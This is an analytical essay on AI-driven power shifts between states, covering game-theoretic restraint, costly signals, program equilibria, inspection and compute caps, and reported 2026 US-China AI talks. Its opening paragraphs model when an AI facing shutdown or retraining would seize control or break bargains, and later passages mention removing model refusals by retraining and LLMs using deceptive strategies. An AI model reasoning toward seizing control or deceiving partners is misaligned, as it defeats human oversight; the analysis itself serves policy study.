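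Unstable goals weaken both the motive for war and the prospects for peace. In Saklakov's model, an AI facing a 10 percent risk of shutdown per period has no incentive to seize control if its discount factor is below about 0.76, even if it would lose nothing by doing so. An AI that expected retraining to change its goals soon might likewise have little reason to secure a long future. It would also have little to lose from breaking a contract, because most of the benefits of trade come later.

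Divisions among AI systems could help people resist an attack, but they would make a general settlement harder to reach. Saklakov conjectures that a single system with an incentive to seize power could destabilise relations with all the others. People might not be able to tell which systems would keep a bargain, and a system that intended to keep it could still be shut down because of what another had done.

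## Making a promise of restraint believable

Governments that granted rights to AI systems could later repeal those rights, and a state with a large lead in AI could just as easily break its promises to rivals. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Liam Patell and Oliver Guest ask how the United States could still convince its adversaries that it would not use such a lead to destroy or subjugate them. Restraint, as they call this strategy, requires the United States to give up using AI against another country's survival, but not to build weaker AI.

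They argue that the United States would make this promise for its own benefit, because the promise would make a preventive attack less likely. During the Cold War, the country sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a nuclear war. The promise would have to cover what American companies build, since rivals may not distinguish them from the state. Chinese military researchers, for instance, saw Google DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo as a sign of American state power.

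### Signals that cost something

An aggressive government can promise restraint as easily as a sincere one, so a costless promise is weak evidence of sincerity. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) distinguishes four ways to attach a cost to a signal, which differ in when the state bears the cost and whether the cost depends on what the state does later.

| Signal | When the state pays | Possible example for AI |
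|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Research on making AI systems refuse to help with aggression |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Yearly payments for foreign inspectors |
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping the promise | Assets that a third party holds as security |

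In Quek's experiments, all four mechanisms could make a signal more credible when the cost was high, and reducible costs could do so even when it was low. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) found that members of Israel's parliament also responded to sunk costs and tied hands, though how much they responded depended on their foreign policy views. But they were judging a country's resolve, and a promise not to use a decisive lead is harder to signal.

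Sunk costs and instalment costs both fail here because an aggressive government has even more reason to incur them than a restrained one. Both governments want to avoid a preventive attack, but the aggressive one also expects to profit from its lead if it avoids one. It will therefore incur any cost that a restrained government would, and the rival learns nothing.

Tying hands can work, and Patell and Guest derive the condition from a simple game. The state chooses a penalty *m* that it will suffer if it uses its lead against its rival. The rival then attacks or waits. If it waits, the state gains the lead and decides whether to use it. An aggressive government, which would gain *V*<sub>D</sub> by doing so, keeps its promise only if

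*V*<sub>D</sub> ≤ *m*.

The same condition applies to reducible costs. Both kinds of government accept the penalty, so the rival still cannot tell which kind it faces. But it no longer needs to know, because the penalty solves the commitment problem: even an aggressive government would keep the promise. An aggressive government would reveal itself by refusing the penalty only if it preferred an early war to either keeping or breaking the promise.

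### When the penalty stops working

In the running example, suppose the United States and a rival split each period's unit equally, an arrangement worth 5 to each, and the United States promises not to demand more. Each side has an even chance of winning a war today, so the rival can expect 4 from fighting. If the United States broke its promise now, it could take 6 and leave its rival 4, a gain of 1. A penalty of 2 in lost trade and reputation would deter it.

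Next period, AI will raise the American chance of winning to 0.9. War will then be worth only 0.8 to the rival, and the United States could take 9.2, a gain of 4.2, so the penalty of 2 will no longer deter it. The rival can foresee this. If it waits, it gets 0.5 today and a future worth 0.8, which total 1.22 after discounting. It gets 4 by attacking now, so it attacks. If the penalty were above 4.2, the rival would wait and get 5.

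Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. The penalty for breaking a promise may also shrink as the lead grows. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, notes that other countries punish treaty-breakers mainly by cutting trade and military cooperation. A country whose economy had outgrown the rest of the world's might not need either.

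The people who made the promise may also leave office, or change their minds once overwhelming power is within reach. Patell and Guest call this the type-shift problem. Write *p* for the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive, *c* for what the rival loses by attacking now instead of enjoying a lasting peace, and *V*<sub>B</sub> for what it loses if the United States exploits its lead. The rival waits only if

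*p* ≤ *c* ÷ *V*<sub>B</sub>.

In the example, *c* is 5 − 4 = 1 and *V*<sub>B</sub> is 5 − 1.22 = 3.78, so the rival can tolerate a chance of about 26 percent. This assumes that an aggressive government would exploit its lead despite the penalty. A penalty that met the first condition would restrain an aggressive successor too, unless the successor wanted the gains more than expected.

### Taking the option away

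A state could instead make aggression impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. For example, it might build AI systems that cannot design weapons capable of disarming a rival, or that refuse to do so even when the government orders it. A rival that was certain of the guarantee would not have to worry about how tempting aggression became or who was in office.

The easiest place to start is the model specification, the document that sets out how a developer wants an AI system to behave. American developers could include respect for other countries' sovereignty, which the UN Charter requires. This would be only a signal, because training does not make systems follow their specifications reliably. Anyone with access to a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, can also cheaply train it to stop refusing requests. A rival would need to know that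 nobody had altered the model since the last inspection and that the United States had no other powerful models in secret data centres.

Special chips might limit what the models running on them can do, but the technology could take several years to develop. Even a system with no obvious military abilities could help invent a weapon that works without the system, and banning all research with possible military uses would rule out much valuable work. Each generation of AI also helps build the next, so a system would have to refuse to help build a successor without the same limits. That would make the limits last, but it would also make mistakes in them hard to correct.

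Institutional checks are more familiar, and they can outlast the leaders who adopt them. Congress could require the president to consult it before any first strike. It could also end the practice of telling only a few committee members and staff about the most secret weapons programmes. Small differences in wording would matter. For example, a 2014 bill on war powers covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so similar wording might not cover an AI-enabled first strike, which could involve no soldiers and end much sooner. New rules for AI weapons could also alarm rivals by suggesting that such weapons were close.

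These checks work best against a president who wants to act alone. They would do little if Congress also wanted to use the lead.

### Hostages, locks and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest also consider more speculative measures, which they think the United States would be very unlikely to accept today. One is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that the United States would lose by breaking its promise. AI chips are a promising choice because the United States could keep them in another country and use them remotely. That country could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked.

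In the example, the chips would have to be worth more than 4.2 to the United States after the shift in power. Chips that look enormously valuable today might be worth little to a country that had since built far better ones. The United States might also take the chips back by force, though it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time. If it was due to get them back on a fixed date, it could wait until then, but the delay might give the rival time to catch up.

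Active shields are weapons with locks that let them fire only in response to aggression. A rival would need to know that the locks worked, that they covered most of the arsenal, and that the United States was not building unlocked replacements. The locks would also need a reliable way to detect an attack. The weapon's owner might try to fake an attack to unlock it, and an enemy might try to hide one to keep it locked. In negotiations, each side would have reason to propose a test for aggression that it secretly knew how to fool. A missile that disabled itself over the rival's territory would be simpler, since it would only have to track its own location, but it would be useless for retaliation there.

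Automatic degradation would punish a first strike by damaging the attacker's own assets, for example by cutting power to its military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar structure. A party's complaint of serious violations would bring back UN sanctions automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. War on the Rocks cites Thomas Schelling's argument that an enemy has less reason to test a threat if the response is automatic. A promise could become more credible in the same way, because a government that broke it could not cancel the penalty.

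A false alarm can also trigger an automatic penalty. Suppose the penalty would destroy assets worth 5 and the system that triggers it would detect 90 percent of first strikes. The expected penalty for a first strike is 4.5, just enough to deter the United States. But if the chance of a false alarm is 1 percent in each period, the United States can expect to lose about 0.46 even if it never breaks its promise. A rival that wanted to weaken the United States might try to cause a false alarm.

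### Promises written in code

Game theorists have shown that machines could, in principle, make self-enforcing promises. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz imagined two players who each submit a program to play a game for them. Each program can read the other's code before acting. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) explains that the two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

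In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two rivals get 3 each if both hold back from building a weapon and 1 each if both build it. A side that builds alone gets 4. Suppose each side submits a program that holds back if the other program is identical to it and builds otherwise. Both hold back and get 3. If one side submitted any other program, its rival's program would build, and that side would get at most 1. Neither side gains by submitting a different program, even though the payoffs have not changed.

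This version is fragile, since even a stray comment in one copy of the code would lead the other to build. The programs in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) avoid this by proving things about each other, so they can cooperate without being identical. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies a program that cooperates if it finds a proof, up to a certain length, that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit it.

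Two copies of this program will cooperate with each other if they can search through long enough proofs, even though the rule they follow seems circular, since each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. This follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, which says that if a proof system can show that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. Here the system can show that a proof of cooperation would lead to cooperation, so it can prove that the copies cooperate. By the same logic, two copies defect against each other if they follow the seemingly more generous rule of cooperating unless they can prove that the other will defect.

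Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, note that the "program" could be a model's weights, a company's bylaws or a constitution. They study programs with only partial information about each other and find that greater transparency makes more cooperation possible. States might therefore benefit from showing each other some of their procedures, even if they kept others secret. However, these experiments used simple programs playing a prisoner's dilemma.

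States are much harder to inspect than programs. The theorems of Critch and colleagues assume that each institution can see the other's true procedures, but a government can publish one rule and secretly follow another. Access to an AI system's weights would not solve this, since nobody can yet reliably prove from them how the system will behave. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes conditional cooperation as difficult with such opaque networks. Language models can write readable programs instead, but Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, found both deceptive and cooperative strategies when models did this.

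The players in these games also cannot replace their programs after seeing what the other side does. A state that gained a decisive lead could replace its program unless something beyond its control kept the old one running, so the original commitment problem would return.

### How much reassurance a rival needs

Some supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction think assurances would not work. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Patell and Guest accept that restraint is weakest when rivals are sure the United States will gain a decisive lead and want to use it. A credible promise might then require several of their measures together and technical breakthroughs. But they think real governments would be less certain, so weaker measures might be enough.

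In the example, the rival attacks if it sees more than a 26 percent chance that the United States will gain the lead and exploit it. If the rival is certain that the lead is coming, the promise alone must reduce that chance. Suppose instead that the rival sees a 60 percent chance of a lead and a 60 percent chance that the United States would exploit one. The combined risk is 36 percent, so it attacks. If the promise cuts the chance of exploitation to 40 percent, the combined risk falls to 24 percent and the rival waits. The United States could also hand over all of today's unit, which would raise the risk the rival could tolerate to about 40 percent.

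In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND's Michael Mazarr doubts that either side will gain a decisive lead, because he expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, with no single moment when one side could impose its will. He therefore proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. This would mainly restrain the side that was falling behind, whereas Patell and Guest want to restrain the side that is ahead.

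Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work. He would add better intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and above all resilience, by which he means preparing society for AI-enabled attacks as well as protecting data centres. If he is wrong that progress will be gradual, the declining side would have the most reason to break its promise just when the other side was relying on it.

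Frelinger and Mueller's "Rideout" strategy relies less on promises. They want the United States to build resilience and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, so that it can avoid disaster however the transition to AGI unfolds. These preparations would still be useful if a rival broke its word, but they would do little to reassure a rival that feared American power.

The rival's own resilience could do more to make an American promise believable. If the rival could keep its chance of winning from falling below 0.4, instead of 0.1, the United States would gain only 1.8 by breaking its promise, and the original penalty of 2 would be enough to deter it.

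## Agreements to slow or limit AI development

A state can more easily keep a promise not to exploit its lead in AI if the lead is small, so governments could try to limit the shift in power itself. They could cap the computing power used for AI, slow development, or share the results so that both sides gain at the same rate.

In the running example, the declining side attacks if it expects its chance of winning to drop from 0.6 to 0.4 in one period, because it would need a payment of 1.92 to hold off and the rising side has only 1. If an agreement spread the same drop evenly over three periods, the largest payment needed would be 0.96, which the rising side could make. If both sides received the new technology together, the chance might stay at 0.6, and neither side would need compensation for a shift in power.

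But the agreement is itself a promise that either side could break. The rising side could secretly develop AI faster than agreed, and either side could leave once it was ahead. After the first of the three steps, the declining side's chance of winning is 0.53. If the rising side then cut that chance straight to 0.4, the declining side would need 1.39 and would again prefer to attack, provided it found out before the drop was complete. The agreement therefore depends on how quickly each side can detect a breach.

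### Finding out in time

A breakout is a dash from the agreed limit to an advantage that the other side can no longer undo. Suppose it takes *T* months and the other side needs *R* months to respond. Only the first *T* − *R* months of monitoring are then of any use. If inspectors have a chance *τ* of detecting the breach in each month, their chance of catching it in time is 1 − (1 − *τ*)<sup>*T*−*R*</sup>. Write *G* for what the cheater gains if it succeeds and *L* for what it loses if the other side catches it in time. Cheating does not pay if

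1 − (1 − *τ*)<sup>*T*−*R*</sup> ≥ *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*).

Suppose keeping the agreement is worth 5 to the cheater, a successful breach 6.8, and an attack by its rival 3.2. The gain from a successful breach (*G*) and the loss from being attacked (*L*) are then both 1.8, so inspectors need at least a 50 percent chance of catching the breach in time. If a breakout takes six months and a response takes two, inspectors have four months to detect the breach. With a 20 percent chance of detecting it each month, their overall chance is 59 percent and the agreement holds. If a breakout takes only four months, the overall chance falls to 36 percent and the agreement fails, but raising the monthly chance to 30 percent would restore it.

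If a breakout takes two months, the left side of the inequality is zero, however good the monitoring is. Even if both sides could watch the breach from its first day, the cheater would still gain, because more information helps preserve the agreement only while there is time to act on it.

Monitoring must also be better when the prize is larger. If a successful cheater would get all 10 units, inspectors would need a 74 percent chance of catching it. If breakout takes six months, they would need about a 28 percent chance of detecting a breach each month.

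The inequality takes the terms of the agreement as fixed. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, show that better terms can sometimes make up for a slow response. In their model, one state may arm, and the other can monitor it and respond with war or its own arms build-up. If monitoring is perfect and reveals nothing else, a breach only returns both sides to where they would have been without an agreement. Suppose two sides are dividing 10 units of value, and an open race would leave the faster side with 5.5 and the slower side with 3.5, and waste 1. The faster side would rather race than accept an equal split. Both sides would prefer an agreement that gave the faster side 5.7 and the slower side 4.3, and the faster side would have no reason to break it if its rival would see the breach at once and go back to racing.

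This result assumes that a state cannot arm much before its rival receives new information. It also means that a state that responds slowly is weaker and has to accept a smaller share.

### What inspectors learn by looking

If enough monitoring could support an agreement, states should limit arms more often than they do. They spent $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, about 2.2 percent of world output, largely without agreed limits. Coe and Vaynman attribute the rarity of arms control to a trade-off between transparency and security. An inspector who checks a military base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

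In the running example, an equal split is worth 5 and victory in war is worth 8, so the monitoring side prefers war once its chance of winning exceeds 62.5 percent. Suppose its chance starts at 50 percent, and what it learns from inspections raises that chance by half a point for each percentage point of monthly detection. If inspectors have four useful months, they must detect about 16 percent of breaches a month. The monitoring side's chance of winning then rises to 58 percent, and the agreement holds. If they have only two useful months, they must detect 29 percent a month. Its chance then rises to nearly 65 percent, so it would rather attack. The other side foresees this and refuses to let the inspectors in.

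Debs and Monteiro trace preventive war over a build-up to the rising side's ability to hide it. Coe and Vaynman explain that the rising side may keep hiding it, even when openness could prevent a war, because its rival cannot commit to using inspections only to check compliance. By Powell's test, a war over a hidden build-up is caused by an information problem, but the build-up stays hidden because of a commitment problem.

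Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in several historical negotiations. Even after suspending its banned weapons programmes, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might reveal its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to make sure Germany remained weaker. The powers did agree to limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections. During the Cold War, most agreements between the superpowers likewise covered weapons that each could monitor from outside.

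These cases rest largely on what officials said and wrote at the time, and a government that wanted to keep arming could have used complaints about spies as an excuse. Still, the theory helps to explain why governments limited some weapons and not others, which an excuse for refusing all limits would not.

### The arms-control "dead zone"

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its military and civilian uses look almost the same, so inspectors would have to examine systems closely to tell them apart. Those systems are also spread throughout the economy and the armed forces, so close inspection would reveal much more than whether a state was complying. The argument builds on their earlier work in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) on how technology with both civilian and military uses affects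 cooperation.

Nuclear power is easier to inspect than AI because its uses are narrow, so an inspector in a nuclear power station learns little about a country's conventional forces. To verify limits on a general AI model, inspectors would probably need to know its algorithms, its training data and how its owner uses it. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals to copy the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI.

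AI will probably make some other weapons harder to limit too. A fleet of farm drones might need only new software to become a military force, so its owner could convert it in hours. A warship without a crew doesn't need living quarters and may look like a cargo vessel.

Governments can, however, make military technology easier to tell apart from civilian technology. Long-range missiles and space rockets looked alike in the early 1960s, until the superpowers put their missiles in hardened underground silos and kept launching space rockets from above ground. Vaynman and Volpe want leading states and companies to form an "AI cartel" that would deliberately create similar differences. Members might run military AI on separate networks or distinct hardware, or give it a watermark that inspectors could detect. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, since members could charge governments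 higher prices, keep access to valuable markets and receive public help with compliance costs.

The cartel could make later limits on AI weapons easier to verify, but it would not slow AI development. A state that wanted to cheat could leave the watermark off, so inspectors would still have to check systems that their owners called civilian. A general model could also shift power by speeding up weapons research, even if it never ran inside a weapon. Vaynman and Volpe assume that the major powers will reach AI milestones at about the same time and that most breakthroughs will become public. If they are right, the shift in power may be small enough to manage. If one state pulls far ahead in secret, watermarks would do little to reassure the others.

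### Limits on computing

A limit on how much computing anyone may use to train a model would apply to military and civilian work alike, so inspectors would not have to distinguish between them, but both sides would give up some civilian benefits. Much of what inspectors would need to measure is physical, such as the number of chips, the electricity they use and how long they run. Governments could track chips from the factory, and large data centres are hard to hide because of their power and cooling equipment.

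Counting chips does not show how they are used, so inspectors could ask for chips that regularly record a short digital fingerprint of the model stored in their memory. A developer would later hand over its training records, and the inspectors would rerun small parts of the training to see whether the results matched the recorded fingerprints. They would also need some assurance that nobody had tampered with the chips.

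A cheater might use unregistered chips, divide the work among several sites, or disguise training as ordinary customer use. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers for scoring, which looks from outside much like answering customers' questions. A data centre may hold trade secrets or run military software, so the trade-off between transparency and security remains. Vaynman and Volpe cite technical work on checking AI systems while revealing less about them, including Matthew Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification* (2021), but doubt that states would accept the transparency that effective checks would require.

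A cheater's breakout time depends mainly on how many chips it already has. Suppose an agreement caps each training run at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a run ten times as large would give a decisive advantage, and each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second.

| Chips available | Days to complete the banned run | Days if better algorithms cut the computing needed to a third |
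|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,894 | 965 |
| 100,000 | 289 | 96 |
| 500,000 | 58 | 19 |

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above a certain size but doesn't limit chips. A secret site with 10,000 chips would then be less dangerous than a declared site with 500,000. If each chip and its cooling used 1.5 kilowatts, the secret site would draw 15 megawatts, which its owner might explain as a factory's demand, but it would need about eight years to finish the banned run. The declared site could finish in under two months. If other parties took two months to respond, even inspectors living at the declared site could not deter a breach. A cap on training runs therefore needs a cap on chips as well, so that a banned run would take longer.

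With 100,000 chips and the earlier payoffs, inspectors would need to detect about 9 percent of breaches a month before the improvement in algorithms and about 45 percent after it. In the earlier example, the inspected side could not safely allow inspections that detected more than 25 percent, so a previously workable agreement would fail even though nobody had bought another chip. The sides could prevent this by lowering the cap on chips as algorithms improved, if they could agree on how much algorithms had improved. They would also have to guess how much computing power a decisive system needs, because nobody knows.

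### What governments and companies have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during President Xi Jinping's state visit, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical, though the American one calls AI "super intelligence".

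The US and China set 27 November as the date for the next round of their AI dialogue, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. That round had not yet taken place on 21 November, two days after Xi and President Trump met in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, expects the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

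The September agreement commits the United States and China to talk and to create a communication channel for AI incidents, but it does not limit any AI system. The White House announcement did not specify the channel's starting date, which incidents would trigger its use, or what each side would have to disclose, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out.

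A working channel could still prevent an accidental war, for instance if one country's AI agents broke into the other's networks without orders. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree on when to notify each other. He thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A government that reports an incident may reveal what its AI can do and where its controls failed, so even this modest arrangement involves the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

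Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Global Times reports that Xi also called for keeping AI under human control (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Neither account mentions any way to check compliance. A government could probably remove a human approval step from its software just before an attack, leaving its rival no time to notice and respond.

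Trump signed the White House accord of 29 September with the heads of the American companies Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding" and ignoring it might embarrass a company. The auditors could eventually supply the incident reports that Triolo thinks a channel with China would need. But the accord does not limit the pace of development, and China is not a party to it, so it gives Chinese leaders little reason to expect a smaller shift in power.

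### Whether slowing one side helps the other

Many American officials oppose limits because they fear that slowing American AI development would help China. Bessent believes American labs must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, AsiaOne reports. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump rejected any global regulation that might control or restrain AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*.

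If the leader halved its pace while a rival seven months behind kept going at the leader's old speed, the lead would disappear in 14 months. The leader's own restraint would then have made it the declining side. However, a rival that learns from the leader would slow down too, as ChinaTalk expects Chinese labs to do. If half of the rival's progress came from following the leader, the lead would last 28 months.

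A joint limit would avoid this problem only if both sides accepted its terms. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. China would therefore want compensation for accepting a limit that preserved the American lead, and the United States would want compensation for accepting one that let China catch up.

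The American government is meanwhile trying to slow China alone. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China may buy is the H200. Bessent said Chinese companies have ordered few of them while China tries to build its own supply. He thinks China is probably many years behind in making chips. If China catches up, foreign sales records will be less useful for estimating how much computing power it has, and an agreement to limit computing power will need more intrusive inspections inside China.
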